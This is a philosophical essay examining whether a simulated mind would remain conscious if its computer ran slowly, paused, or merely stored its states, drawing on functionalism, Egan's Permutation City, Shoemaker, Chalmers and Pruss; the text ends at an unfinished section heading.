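# Would a simulated mind stay conscious if its computer ran with long gaps between steps, and does it need a simulated world?

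## What is the puzzle, and what must be assumed for it to arise?

A computer simulates a mind in steps. It stores a description of the mind at one moment, applies a fixed rule to calculate the description a moment later, and repeats. On a popular view of consciousness, a computer that did this accurately enough for a human brain would have experiences much like those of the person whose brain it was. But the rule doesn't specify how long the computer waits between steps, so its operator could leave an hour between them, or a year. The operator could also record every description and load the records back in order, or leave them on a disk and never run anything again. The puzzle is which of these changes, if any, would stop the experience. A related question is whether the mind needs surroundings, real or simulated, that keep pace with it.

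Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness. A system is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that system. In *AI and Consciousness*, a sceptical survey of the field, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) defines the term mostly by example, such as the sting of a pinched hand, thirst, and a tune hummed silently. The visual processing that determines an object's shape from the light on the retina is also mental, but it isn't conscious. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether consciousness is present, which is a large part of why they rely so heavily on thought experiments.

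Functionalism is a family of views about what makes a physical system conscious. For a functionalist, pain is whatever state is typically caused by tissue damage and typically causes groaning, avoidance and calls to the doctor. The material does not matter as long as something plays this causal role, so an octopus or an alien with no human neurons could be in pain. Computational functionalism is the stronger view that carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever the material.

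### The rule, the clock and the machine

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a post on the forum LessWrong that credits Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* for its ideas, supposes that the simulated mind is a three-dimensional cellular automaton, which is a grid of cells that each hold a number, with a simple rule that gives every cell its next number from the present ones. Even Conway's Game of Life, which also has a simple rule but uses a flat grid whose cells are only on or off, can carry out any computation that a digital computer can, given the right starting pattern.

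The state of the simulation is everything it stores at one step, which in this model is the whole grid of numbers. A transition is the change from one state to the next under the rule. Write s(n) for the state after n steps and F for the rule, and the simulation comes down to

s(n+1) = F(s(n)),

starting from some first state s(0). In a real computer a signal, the clock tick, triggers each transition. Between two transitions comes a gap, a stretch in which the machine only holds its state.

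The letter n counts steps, and the formula has no term for seconds. We therefore need to distinguish simulated time, which is counted in steps of the simulation, from physical time, which is measured by an ordinary clock. This applies to digital computation in general, not only to cellular automata. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that the theory of digital computation distinguishes computations by their steps, regardless of how long each step takes.

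F is mathematical, but a physical machine has to carry it out. Implementation is the relation between a computation and a physical process that runs it. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the problem is to say when a physical change from p1 to p2 implements the computational change from s1 to s2. The most permissive answer requires only a mapping from physical states to computational states under which the physical changes mirror the computational ones. By this standard, a great many physical processes implement computations. For example, a rock warming in the morning sun passes through four successive temperatures. If we label them 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock implements a device that flips back and forth between two states.

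Most later accounts add a condition that excludes the rock. On a causal account, the first physical state must cause the second. The rock fails this condition because the sun changes its temperature, and being at one temperature does not make a rock move to the next. On a counterfactual account, the system must also be such that, if it had been in some other state, it would have gone on to the right next state. The rock fails this condition too, because at the same temperature in the evening it would cool.

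The choice between these accounts affects the puzzle. In a summary of his work on computer architecture, *implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, Derek Shiller argues that a complete functionalist theory needs an account of which organisation consciousness requires and an account of what a physical system must be like to implement it. Two people can agree on the required organisation and still disagree about whether a slowed, paused or replayed machine is running the mind at all.

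### A simulated second, stretched

Suppose that one second of the mind's life takes 10,000 steps, so that each step stands for a tenth of a millisecond. The physical length of a simulated second then depends only on the computer's clock. (The LessWrong post also uses the figure 10,000, but for the number of times the computer updates its memory in a physical second. It leaves open how many updates make up a simulated second.)

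| Physical time from one step to the next | One simulated second (10,000 steps) | One simulated day (864 million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a millisecond | 1 second | 1 day |
| 1 second | 2 hours 47 minutes | about 27 years |
| 1 hour | about 417 days | about 98,600 years |
| 1 year | 10,000 years | 864 million years |

A brain simulation might well need more steps per simulated second than this, which would multiply every figure below the top row but change nothing else about the case.

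At one step an hour, the computer needs more than a year to simulate one second of pain, and for nearly all of that time it is idle, with a grid of numbers in its memory. Yet state 5,001 is the same grid it would have been at full speed, because F computes it from state 5,000 alone. Shiller, whom Campero and colleagues quote, imagines a pause of 1,000 years in the middle of an experience. Does the experience continue through the pause, or does the subject feel nothing during it? And if the clock ticked only once every thousand years, would the experience come and go with the ticks?

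### Four cases

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* sets out four scenarios, each a small alteration of the one before.

In the starting case, the computer runs the simulation by computing each state from the previous one. The grid contains the mind and an environment for it to interact with, which the author calls "necessary for a valid conscious experience" without giving an argument. Nothing enters or leaves the grid, so this is a closed simulation. The author adds that such a simulation may run slower than real time without any difference to the simulated mind, because the mind's world slows down with it. All the rows of the table above are versions of this case.

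While the simulation runs, the computer saves every state, and the saved states form a complete record of the run, called the trace. Later the computer replays the trace by loading its states into memory one after another, like the frames of a film. The author stipulates that loading a state takes exactly as long as computing it did, so the memory holds the same states in the same order for the same lengths of time, but the computer no longer computes them.

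In the third case, the trace stays on the disk and is never loaded. All the states of the mind's life are present at once, and any order among them is spatial. The author then imagines splitting the trace between two disks, splitting it further until each frame has its own disk, and moving the disks apart, first to different countries and finally to different galaxies. The author reasons that the frames were already separate, so it is hard to say why more distance between them should matter.

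The author thinks the running simulation seems conscious, at least to a functionalist, and tentatively thinks the same of the replay because the memory goes through an identical progression. The author no longer has that intuition about the disk, though "it's hard to put a finger on why", and finds it hardly believable that the scattered frames are a mind. The post ends with the author still confused. These are the intuitions of one person who disclaims any background in philosophy of mind, and they aren't evidence about which of the four would be conscious. The scenarios are useful because each one removes a single thing.

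### Slowness, gaps and running

Discussions of these cases easily run together three questions that can have different answers.

A simulation is slow when a simulated second takes much longer than a physical one, but it can be slow without any long gaps. For example, a processor might need an hour of uninterrupted work for each transition. It would never be idle, and a simulated second would still take 417 days.

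A simulation can have long gaps without being slow. Suppose a fast processor computes the 10,000 steps of a simulated second in a thousandth of a second, then holds its state until the full second is up. The simulation runs at normal speed, but nothing happens in the machine for 99.9 per cent of the time. Anyone who worries that experience lapses while the state is merely held should worry about this computer, but perhaps not about the feeble computer.

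The replay and the stored trace raise the question of whether a computation has to run at all for there to be consciousness, which is separate from how fast it runs. *The conscious tape*, another LessWrong post, reaches this question from computational functionalism. If consciousness is something that a computation produces, and a tape can hold the whole product, it is unclear why the tape should not be conscious even when nothing is running it. *Time, Panpsychism, and Substrate Independence* makes the bolder claim that it doesn't matter whether anyone keeps running the Game of Life, because its future steps are already mathematically fixed. Schwitzgebel, however, takes it to be very plausibly part of the concept of consciousness that experiences are events, and events happen at particular times. Anyone who thinks the tape is conscious has to deny this or explain when its experiences happen.

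If a trace that nobody ever runs is enough for experience, then a slow or interrupted run is almost certainly enough too. The reverse does not follow, because one can consistently hold that a mind run at one step a year is fully conscious but a replay of the same states is not.

All of this also depends on the mind's surroundings. In the closed simulation, mind and world share a clock, so slowing one slows the other. A mind could instead take its input from a camera in an ordinary street and send its output to a robot there. It would then be coupled to the real world, meaning that causal influence runs both ways. At one step an hour, the traffic would be long gone before one simulated millisecond had passed. *The conscious tape* addresses this difficulty in half a sentence, with the claim that one can surely supply a simulated world at the right speed for a slow algorithm. That is true of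 the closed case, but it leaves open what to think of a slowed mind whose world does not slow down.

### Who has to answer

The puzzle arises for anyone who accepts that the closed simulation, running at ordinary speed, would be conscious, even if they have no full theory of consciousness. The usual reason for accepting this is a fairly specific kind of functionalism, which a person can reject and still be a functionalist.

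Schwitzgebel's essay *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* distinguishes the versions of functionalism. Bare functionalism is the claim that causal relations to stimuli, to behaviour and to other mental states determine what mental state a system is in. A bare functionalist can insist that some of those relations be concrete. Just as a computer model of an oven can't cook a turkey, a system with no tendency to scream or pull away is perhaps not in pain, however closely its internal states match those of someone who is. Computational functionalists drop this requirement and hold that the right abstract relations among inputs, internal states and outputs are enough, whatever the inputs and outputs physically are. Digital computational functionalism adds that the computation can be digital, with discrete states that change in discrete steps. Some functionalists reject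 this addition because they think the relevant computation is analog, with quantities that vary continuously.

The puzzle arises in its sharp form for the digital computational version of functionalism, which makes the sequence of steps sufficient for consciousness and leaves out physical time. A bare functionalist, by contrast, could rule out the closed simulation at the outset because it has no concrete inputs or outputs, or could include the speed of a reaction in the causal role that defines a mental state. Campero and colleagues hold that requiring correct physical timing departs from the letter of computational functionalism but not from its spirit, and they do not count this requirement as a reason to think that digital machines cannot be conscious.

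Some functionalists also doubt that present hardware can support consciousness. Shiller suggests that the parts of a conscious system may have to persist over time, as the major parts of a brain do, whereas a computer keeps moving the same value to different memory cells. If the parts must persist, an ordinary computer might not qualify even at full speed.

Others have no puzzle to solve, because they hold that no digital computer is conscious at any speed. Campero and colleagues sort objections to machine consciousness by their force, and several fall into the class that makes digital consciousness strictly impossible:

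- Roger Penrose, following John Lucas, argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human insight reaches truths that no computational system can derive.
- Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that consciousness depends on chaotic interaction between brain, body and environment, which a digital machine can at best approximate.
- Johnjoe McFadden places consciousness in the brain's electromagnetic field and predicts that conventional computers will never have it.
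- Some proponents of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the physical causal structure of a system, deny it to standard digital computers whatever program they run. (Schwitzgebel describes the same theory as potentially quite liberal about machines. The two descriptions are easier to reconcile once one sees that what counts on this theory is the hardware's causal structure, so running the right program settles nothing.)

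*The Abstraction Fallacy (2026)*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, also argues against this possibility. It holds that symbolic computation is a description rather than an intrinsic physical process, and that the description depends on an experiencing agent to divide continuous physics into meaningful states. On this view, AI can simulate consciousness but never instantiate it. John Searle's argument against machine understanding also implies that the simulated mind would not be conscious. Schwitzgebel notes that Searle and Penrose both limit their doubts to standard computers and leave open that another kind of artificial system could be conscious. The machine in the puzzle is a standard computer, so their doubts apply to it.

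People who think digital consciousness is unlikely but possible can still ask whether a simulated mind, if it were conscious at 10,000 steps a second, would still be conscious at one step a year. Anil Seth and Peter Godfrey-Smith both stress how much of the brain's biology a computer leaves out, and Campero and colleagues classify their objections as making digital consciousness improbable but not impossible.

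## Would a simulated person notice that the clock had slowed or stopped?

To notice a change in the clock, a simulated person would need something inside the simulation to go differently because of it. A wall clock might disagree with a wristwatch, say, or the person might remember everything going blank. In a closed simulation nothing of the kind can happen. Each state depends only on the one before, so the state after n steps is just the result of applying the rule F to the first state n times:

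s(n) = Fⁿ(s(0)).

The operator can run the computer's steps on any schedule, perhaps with an hour of outside time between steps, or with short gaps everywhere except for one of a thousand years. The schedule doesn't change the sequence of states. The simulated person's memories, judgements and reports at any step are features of the states up to that step, so they don't change either. If a simulated friend asks whether time has just stopped, the person will give the same answer, word for word, as at full speed.

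This is the main argument that gaps do no harm. It comes close to proving that the person wouldn't notice them, but it relies on some conditions. With input from outside, the rule becomes s(n+1) = F(s(n), i(n)), where i(n) is whatever arrives at step n, and that input can reveal the delay. The date read from the computer's hardware clock also counts as input. The memory must also hold its contents faithfully. Over a gap of a thousand years a few stored numbers might well flip, and the person might then notice the damage, though not the wait. And if the rule uses random numbers, they must not depend on when the computer draws them.

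### Counting to ten in *Permutation City*

Egan (1994) turns the argument into a series of experiments in *Permutation City*. Paul Durham wakes as a "Copy", a simulation of a scanned human brain and body, in a simulated flat. His simulated brain runs seventeen times slower than the original, so when he counts to ten at one-second intervals, nearly three minutes pass outside. The original Durham, who runs the experiment, disappears from the Copy's screen during each count so that the Copy gets no cues about how much time is passing outside.

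In the first series, the experimenter varies the interval of simulated time between complete descriptions of the Copy, which the novel calls the time resolution. The standard interval is 1 millisecond. The experimenter raises it to 5, 10, 20 and finally 10,000 milliseconds, when the Copy's whole count falls between one complete description and the next. A second Copy receives the same sensations at the standard setting, as a control. The first Copy feels uneasy about what the experimenter is doing to him, but otherwise finds his experience unchanged. The experimenter finds only small discrepancies between the two Copies, and these soon fade.

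The experimenter varies how coarse the steps are, not how long the computer waits between them, though readers often remember this as an experiment with a slow clock. At the coarsest setting, the computer goes from s(0) to s(10,000) through partial results that it discards, and the experimenter compares this to the fact that (1 + 2) + 3 = 1 + (2 + 3). The slow clock comes up only in a passing thought later that day, when the man wonders whether he would have felt just the same if people flicking abacus beads had done the calculations over millennia. He decides, with some outrage, that "the answer had to be yes".

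In the second series, the computer again produces a complete description for every millisecond, but out of order. It runs through the states in reverse, then the odd-numbered ones before the even-numbered ones, then every tenth state in ten passes, and eventually all 10,000 in a pseudo-random order. He still notices nothing. Unlike the first series, this one has a problem, because the computer needs s(9,999) before it can use the rule to calculate s(10,000). Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, agrees that skipping ahead would almost certainly be impossible. He included the scenes because they seemed the simplest way to dramatise the idea that the arrangement of the states in time or space should make no difference to the Copy. He also describes a version that could work, in which the computer first calculates all the intermediate states in some disguised encoding.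 But then an ordinary run has already taken place and any experience could be due to that run, so the shuffling adds little to the case for slow clocks.

Egan says that the experiments "prove nothing", because the Copy's final state is a foregone conclusion whatever the computer does along the way. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a later chapter also reveals that the man who did the counting was the flesh-and-blood Durham, with his memories of the time after the scan suppressed, so even within the story the reassuring reports came from an ordinary brain.

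### Shoemaker's frozen regions

Twenty-five years earlier, the philosopher Shoemaker (1969) described a similar case without computers. In *Time Without Change*, he asked whether time could pass while nothing changed, and imagined a world with three regions. Now and then one region freezes for exactly a year. All motion, growth and decay in it stop, while people in the other two look on. When they go in afterwards, the eggs are still fresh and the beer still has its foam. A man frozen mid-sentence finishes the sentence, and neither he nor his listeners notice the break.

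A paused simulation is like one of these local freezes. The computer is the frozen region, and the operator lives in a region where the clocks keep going. Shoemaker was mainly interested in a harder case, in which everything freezes at once. In his world, region A freezes every third year, B every fourth and C every fifth, so all three should freeze together every sixtieth year. Nobody can observe a total freeze, but he argues that the inhabitants would have good grounds to believe in it. A rival hypothesis, on which all three regions skip that year's freeze, fits their observations equally well but is more complicated. Warmbrod, in *Time, change and time without change*, rejects this argument on the basis of a hypothesis about how we measure time, but defends its conclusion with a revised version of the argument. Their disagreement doesn't affect the paused simulation, because outside clocks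 can time the pause.

Shoemaker's people can work out that there have been gaps because they see other regions freeze while their own keeps going. When the clock stops the whole grid at once, a simulated person sees no such pattern. They can suspect that the clock has stopped, as anyone can, but they have no evidence for it. The operator could halt only part of the grid, but that would change the states, and it would no longer be the same simulation.

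Shoemaker also worries about what could end a total freeze. The frozen state alone cannot end it, because if that state were enough to cause the next change, the change would have followed at once and there would have been no freeze. This problem doesn't arise for a computer, because a clock tick ends the gap between steps.

Shoemaker makes the natural assumption that the frozen man is conscious before and after his freeze (he describes the people in a frozen region as unconscious for the year). But the freeze interrupts a life that otherwise goes on at the normal pace, with years of ordinary brain activity on either side. A simulation run at one step an hour has no normal stretches, because there is a gap before and after every step. So someone could accept all of Shoemaker's story and still doubt that the slowed mind has any experience. The story gives much better support for the claim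 that a mind can be conscious before and after a pause than for the claim that it can be conscious when run slowly from start to finish.

### Unnoticed is not the same as felt

The argument from the succession of states shows that nobody inside the simulation would notice a gap, but not that anybody inside experiences anything. A simulated thunderstorm also goes through the same states at every clock speed, and it experiences nothing. The simulated person's testimony doesn't settle the matter, because even at one step a year the rule would make them complain of a headache whether or not anything hurt.

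The argument needs a further premise, that two runs with the same sequence of states have the same experiences. Anyone who thinks speed matters to consciousness will deny this.

The philosopher David Chalmers gives the best-known defence of a premise of this kind in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He argues for the principle of organizational invariance, which holds that any two systems with the same functional organization, at a fine enough grain, have qualitatively identical experiences. To specify a functional organization, one lists the components, the possible states of each, how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all of them and on any inputs, and how the outputs depend on earlier states. The specification need not mention how many seconds anything takes. The slowed computer has the same components, states and dependencies as the fast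 one, so the principle seems to imply that the slowed mind would have the same experiences as the fast one.

For two systems to share an organization, Chalmers requires them to be in corresponding states at the time in question. Otherwise, his sleeping twin would count as sharing his organization. A fast run and a slow run that start together are almost never in the same state at the same physical time, so we have to match them by step number instead. Chalmers also describes systems in enough detail to fix how they are disposed to behave, and a robot that takes a year to pull its hand off a stove hardly behaves as a normal person does. This problem disappears in a closed simulation, because the stove is slow as well. But Chalmers's own examples involve a body that responds to its surroundings in the normal way, so applying his principle to a closed simulation extends it beyond those examples.

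### Slowing the clock by one per cent at a time

Chalmers supports the principle with his fading-qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). Suppose a silicon duplicate of a conscious person, with the same functional organization, had no experience. We could get from the person to the duplicate by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, and experience would have to disappear somewhere along the way. If it vanished all at once, we could switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping a single neuron and its chip back and forth, which Chalmers finds barely credible. If it faded instead, someone in the middle of the series, whom he calls Joe, would have a brain that is partly silicon. Watching a basketball game, Joe would praise the bright red uniforms while seeing a tepid pink, and complain of a throbbing headache while feeling a mild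 twinge.

We can build the same kind of series by slowing the clock. The closed simulation starts with a tenth of a millisecond between steps, and each adjustment lengthens that interval by one per cent. About 1,750 adjustments bring it to an hour, and about 2,660 bring it to a year. If the simulated person is conscious at the first setting and not at the last, experience either stops abruptly or fades along the way. If it stops abruptly, there are two neighbouring settings, one per cent apart, where the person has an unbearable headache at one and feels nothing at the other, and the operator can turn the headache on and off by switching between them. If it fades, then at some settings the person has a faint headache and sincerely describes it as unbearable, because the states that produce the description have not changed.

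Chalmers's argument implies that even a steep drop would not avoid both outcomes. Small causes sometimes have large effects, as in chaotic systems, but he argues that the dependence is still continuous, so intermediate values exist even if they are hard to find. The operator of the simulation could look for them by adjusting the clock more finely.

Slowing the clock makes a cleaner series of cases than replacing neurons in one respect. The operator replaces no part of the machine, so a loss of experience couldn't depend on a change of material. But a critic can suggest, more naturally here than in Chalmers's case, that experience might keep its full strength during each transition and lapse in each gap, so that slowing the clock spreads it out without dimming it. The person would then be right about how bad the headache is and wrong only in thinking it continuous. Whether the person feels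 anything in the gaps is a separate question.

The argument depends on the premise that a rational subject whose mind is working properly is not systematically mistaken about its own experience. Chalmers defends this by pointing to the conscious beings we know, who generally judge their experiences correctly when they aren't distracted or irrational. He thinks that denying the premise means accepting a strong dissociation between consciousness and cognition, and that we have little reason to believe in one.

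An opponent could reply that the conscious beings we know all have brains that run at roughly the usual speed. If experience depends on speed and judgement does not, we should expect the two to match at familiar speeds and differ at others, so the person with the faint headache should not surprise us. An opponent could also deny that the slowed person is mistaken, on the ground that a judgement is more than the functional state that leads to the words. Chalmers acknowledges that he relies on a functional construal of judgement when he says that Joe judges wrongly.

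Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* offers another way to resist Chalmers, which is to assume that consciousness is associated with vagueness, together with a second assumption. Applied to the clock, this might mean that at some speeds there is no fact of the matter about whether the person is conscious, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Perhaps nobody in that range of borderline cases would be both definitely conscious and definitely wrong about their own experience.

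Chalmers presents the argument as a way of showing what people must accept if they deny the principle, and doesn't claim that it is a proof. In the case of the slowed clock, I think anyone who holds that slowness destroys experience must accept either a sharp threshold, or people who are badly wrong about what they feel, or some account of judgement or vagueness that makes these consequences less strange. That seems to me a real drawback, but one that a person strongly convinced that speed matters could reasonably accept.

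### Pencil and paper

That conviction comes mostly from cases in which the simulation looks absurd. One is the "Pen & Paper Argument", which Vasco, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, reposted there from a website that collects arguments for and against digital consciousness. A clerk could carry out a computer's algorithm by hand, doing every multiplication on paper. If the algorithm makes the computer conscious, the clerk could use it to produce one second of the experience you are having now, even if the work took a thousand years. On the assumptions of the last section, that is about one step every five weeks. If the clerk worked out how the simulated person would answer "Are you conscious?", the answer would be yes, but a sceptic may not believe it.

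The post lists two replies, each with a difficulty. A functionalist can accept the conclusion and deny that its weirdness counts against it, since modern physics is weird too. But then the functionalist can't dismiss rival theories, such as the view that everything is conscious, merely for being weird. The functionalist can instead add a condition that the clerk fails to meet, for example that the computation must be sufficiently concentrated in space and time. This condition might have testable consequences, but it is hard to justify and gives up some of what made computational functionalism attractive.

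The case is flawed as evidence about slowness because it changes several things at once. The clerk is slow, but also replaces the machine's circuits with a human being who reads and writes symbols. To find out which change bothers us, we can imagine a clerk who writes fast enough for the simulated person to chat with us at normal speed, and then an ordinary computer that takes five weeks over each step. Anyone who still can't believe that the fast clerk's simulated person is conscious is objecting to paper, or to computation in general, and slowness has little to do with the objection.

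Vasco's own objection is of this general kind. Digital computers only perform AND, OR and NOT operations, and Vasco does not see how any set of these operations could be conscious, at any speed. Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, makes a similar argument more formally. He claims to show, through a chain of equivalences, that a brain working purely by classical physics could produce experience no better than writing out a certain sequence of digits could. He thinks the most plausible response is that classical physics is not enough to produce experience. A functionalist could accept the equivalence and conclude instead that writing out the digits does produce experience, though Salom would then ask where, when and why it occurs.

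Critics of functionalism have long used examples like these, including Ned Block's population of China, organised to work like a brain, and John Searle's water pipes. Chalmers replies that it seems just as unlikely that a hundred billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do. His reply weakens the intuition that the clerk's calculations aren't conscious, but it gives no positive reason to think they are.

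### Is time dilation a fair comparison?

In the comments on Vasco's post, a user called Toby asks what is so strange about a moment of experience that takes a thousand years. If every process in your brain slowed down, your experiences would take longer too. This would happen, as measured from Earth, if you were on a spaceship travelling close to the speed of light, and nobody would conclude that you had stopped being conscious.

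Vasco replies that the traveller's brain is not slow in its own frame of reference, as measured by a clock on the ship. The traveller ages normally and comes home to find that more time has passed on Earth. Computational functionalism makes a bolder claim, that a computation can be conscious however slowly it runs by a clock right beside it. Toby answers that Earth's frame of reference is equally valid, and that in this frame the traveller has experiences more slowly.

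Both descriptions of the traveller are correct, but the comparison with the computer fails at the point that Vasco identifies. In special relativity, if a clock that travels with a system measures an interval Δτ between two events in it, an observer who sees the system move at speed v measures

Δt = Δτ / √(1 − v²/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Since Δt is never smaller than Δτ, the travelling clock gives the shortest interval that any such observer will find. For the brain on the ship, that clock shows perfectly normal timing. For a computer that ticks once an hour, it shows an hour, and there is no frame in which the ticks come faster. Someone who thinks that experience requires a certain speed can say that the speed in the system's own frame is what counts, and the spaceship is then no counterexample.

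Toby's example does answer a cruder objection, that a second of experience couldn't take a thousand years by anyone's clock. But it fits steady slowness better than gaps, because time dilation stretches every process on the ship evenly, whereas a computer with a slow clock may finish each transition quickly and then sit idle. The man in Egan's novel runs into a related limit when he appeals to relativity to defend his shuffled states. He admits that relativity can stretch one observer's time as another sees it, but can't cut it up and rearrange the pieces.

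Vasco suggests a cryopreserved brain as a closer comparison, and doubts that it is conscious. But a functionalist can agree, because a brain in storage has stopped going from one state to the next. A fair test would need a brain that went through all its usual states, in the usual order, at a thousandth of the usual speed by a clock in the same room.

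## What happens during a gap, and how long does a slowed experience last?

Campero and colleagues quote Derek Shiller's questions about when an experience occurs. Shiller asks whether it continues through a 1,000-year pause, and whether it comes and goes with the ticks of a very slow clock.

The simulated person's reports can't settle whether an experience stretches across a pause, because those reports are the same on every schedule. If a headache did stretch across the pause, it would seem no longer to them than it does in an uninterrupted run.

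### Four possible answers

If the closed simulation runs at one step a year, a simulated second takes 10,000 years. Suppose the person has a headache throughout one such second, and the machine needs a microsecond for each of the 10,000 steps. The machine then spends a total of one hundredth of a second computing.

The headache might occur in the states that the machine holds, in which case it lasts for nearly all of the 10,000 years. This fits the view that what a person feels at any moment depends only on their state at that moment. But each state covers only a tenth of a millisecond of the person's life, and it is hard to believe that anyone could have a headache in so short a time, however long the machine holds the state.

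If the headache occurs in the transitions instead, the answer to Shiller's question about the slow clock is yes, and the experience comes in microsecond bursts a year apart. One transition also advances the person's life by only a tenth of a millisecond, so the slices are as thin as before.

Someone bothered by the thin slices might say that the headache belongs to the whole run. A game of chess by post lasts from the first move to the last, including days when neither player looks at the board. The headache could likewise be one event lasting 10,000 years, even though no gap taken alone contains any pain.

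Or the headache may have no exact physical date. The sequence of states would put its parts in order, but the question of what the person is feeling in the 6,000th year of the run would have no answer. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers something like this for chatbots built on large language models, which write their replies one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token comes from a separate computation, and an operator could interrupt the process between two turns of a conversation, between two tokens, or partway through computing a token. A mouse running from a cat can't pause like that. The paper suggests that people may come to call such systems conscious but decline to apply some concepts to them, including the temporal character of experience. That would leave "a hole of inscrutability" in their conception of this kind of consciousness. The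 suggestion is about how people might talk, and it fits poorly with Schwitzgebel's point that experiences are events that happen at particular times, although "some time during the run" is still a time, if a vague one.

| Where the experience occurs | The headache at one step a year | The headache during a single 1,000-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| In the held states | Fills practically all of the 10,000 years | Continues, without seeming any longer |
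| In the transitions | 10,000 bursts, adding up to a hundredth of a second | Stops, then resumes |
| Over the run as a whole | One event 10,000 years long | Is still in progress, but the pause contains no pain of its own |
| At no exact date | Has an order but no timetable | No answer |

### Freezing the processor

The philosopher Alexander Pruss argues in *Consciousness in transitions* (2017) that if a computer is conscious because of what it computes, its consciousness must occur in and through the transitions between its states. A processor goes through a flurry of computation and then stays in a constant state until the next clock tick. If someone suddenly cooled the computer to near absolute zero while it was holding a state, it would go on holding that state. Pruss finds it implausible that the frozen computer would be conscious. A computer waiting for its next tick is functionally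 very similar, so he finds it implausible that the waiting computer is conscious either. He says that he is only trying to work out what the best functionalist view would be like.

A critic might say the difference is that the cold would also stop the clock. Pruss replies that the clock is not part of the conscious system. A person could supply the ticks by tapping a telegraph key without their hand becoming part of the computer's mind.

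Pruss's argument needs some changes to fit real hardware. The most common kind of computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so circuits have to rewrite it many times a second. Holding a state in such a machine therefore takes repeated activity, which extreme cold might well disrupt. Pruss could instead use magnetic memory, which keeps its contents without power.

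A harder problem is that the waiting processor would compute the next state if a tick arrived now, while a processor near absolute zero perhaps would not. On the counterfactual account of implementation, whether a system runs a computation depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances, so a functionalist who accepts that account has a principled reason to treat the two processors differently. Pruss could stipulate hardware that works at any temperature, but then the frozen computer is just a cold computer waiting for a tick, and the example is much less persuasive.

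The argument depends on the conviction that a frozen system has no experience. That conviction probably comes from animals, in which deep cold stops nearly all activity. Someone who thinks that held states are conscious can reply that temperature makes no difference and that the frozen computer is conscious too. Pruss has given a good reason to treat the frozen computer and the waiting computer alike, but only intuition says that neither is conscious. (It is a widely shared intuition.)

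Shiller's Brain Transducer, described in *implementational considerations for digital consciousness*, lends some support to the same conclusion. This imagined machine takes in a brain frozen in a single state, dismantles it, and uses new atoms to build a frozen brain in the state the old one would have reached next. Feeding each output back in produces a series of frozen brains that matches, state for state, a brain having an experience. Shiller's intuition is that the series would not be conscious, though he claims only that this is plausible even if functionalism is true. If he is right, having the right states in the right order isn't enough for consciousness. But he attributes the lack of consciousness to the change of materials from one brain to the next, and a computer that kept its states in the same memory cells would not have that problem.

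Even if Pruss is right that no experience occurs in the gaps, it doesn't follow that experience occurs in each individual transition. Everything Pruss says about the frozen processor is compatible with the headache belonging to the run as a whole, just as a tune belongs to a sequence of notes and not to any single note or the silence between them.

It is also unclear what counts as one transition. An ordinary processor performs many smaller operations to calculate each new state of the grid, and it briefly holds its intermediate results after each one. If experience lapses whenever the machine is holding, it lapses many times within every simulated step. Pruss's conclusion therefore implies that a simulated mind's experience is intermittent even at normal speed, and that a slow clock only makes the interruptions longer.

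### A whole life at one turn of a crank

In a 2020 post, Pruss also removes the time that transitions take. He imagines a Newtonian world with frictionless, perfectly rigid gears that mesh perfectly, so that connected gears all move at the same instant. An enormous system of these gears does all the computing that a deterministic brain does in a lifetime, with different gears for different intermediate results. A single turn of a crank then does the computing for the whole life. The results for old age depend on the results for childhood, so they come later in the order of explanation but not in time.

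Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false, or a mind can experience many years of conscious life without any real time passing. A computational functionalist who says that speed is irrelevant seems committed to the second option, because if a simulated second can take 10,000 years, it is unclear why it couldn't also take no time at all.

One could deny that the machine is possible, or that it would compute anything. A commenter called Ian points out that a real device has to dissipate some energy to settle into a new state, and doubts that a frictionless one could compute. Pruss answers that the friction needn't be zero, as long as one turn of the crank moves everything. But nothing in our world is perfectly rigid either. A push travels through steel at roughly five kilometres a second, so real gears would compute in sequence. A functionalist could say that a theory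 of consciousness only has to be true in worlds with physics like ours, though this reply is uncomfortable for someone who thinks only the computation matters.

Some theories of consciousness can also rule out consciousness in the gears for reasons unrelated to time. Pruss imagines the machine without feedback, so results pass only forwards. Campero and colleagues explain that integrated information theory gives any purely feed-forward system a score of zero.

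Pruss worries most about confusing real time with external time. A system may have an internal time, consisting of the causal order of the interactions within it, that is as real as the time on a clock beside it. If so, the life in the gears does contain real succession. Pruss thinks this would require the gears to form a unified substance.

Another commenter, Brian, argues against this way out. His example is a day that begins with a sensation of red and ends with a sensation of green. He finds it very plausible that any stream of experience exactly like that day's must include a green sensation that occurs objectively after a red one, but in the gears nothing occurs after anything else. Pruss replies that time travel would also violate this principle, because a traveller could see red, go back a century and then see green. Saving the principle requires counting the traveller's internal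 time as objective, and then perhaps the gears have an objective internal time too.

Pruss then offers a case against his own suggestion. Alice, a conscious, deterministic computer, thinks about calculus for four days, and then the operator backs up her memory. She thinks about the foundations of mathematics on day 5 and group theory on day 6. The operator then restores the backup, and on day 7 she repeats her day 5 thoughts about foundations. Nothing she computes on day 7 depends on day 6. Yet Pruss holds that the experiences of day 7 come after those of day 6 for her, because if day 5 was very unpleasant, it would be rational for her to dread day 7 at the end of day 6. If he is right, causal order does not determine the order of experience. But one could instead say that the restored Alice continues only from day 4, and that the Alice of day 6 should fear being erased instead.

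A functionalist can reject the crank and accept the slow clock by holding that experience requires real succession but no particular rate. Even at one step a year, state 5,001 really comes after state 5,000. The crank is a problem only for those who think physical time makes no difference at all.

### A minimum density of events

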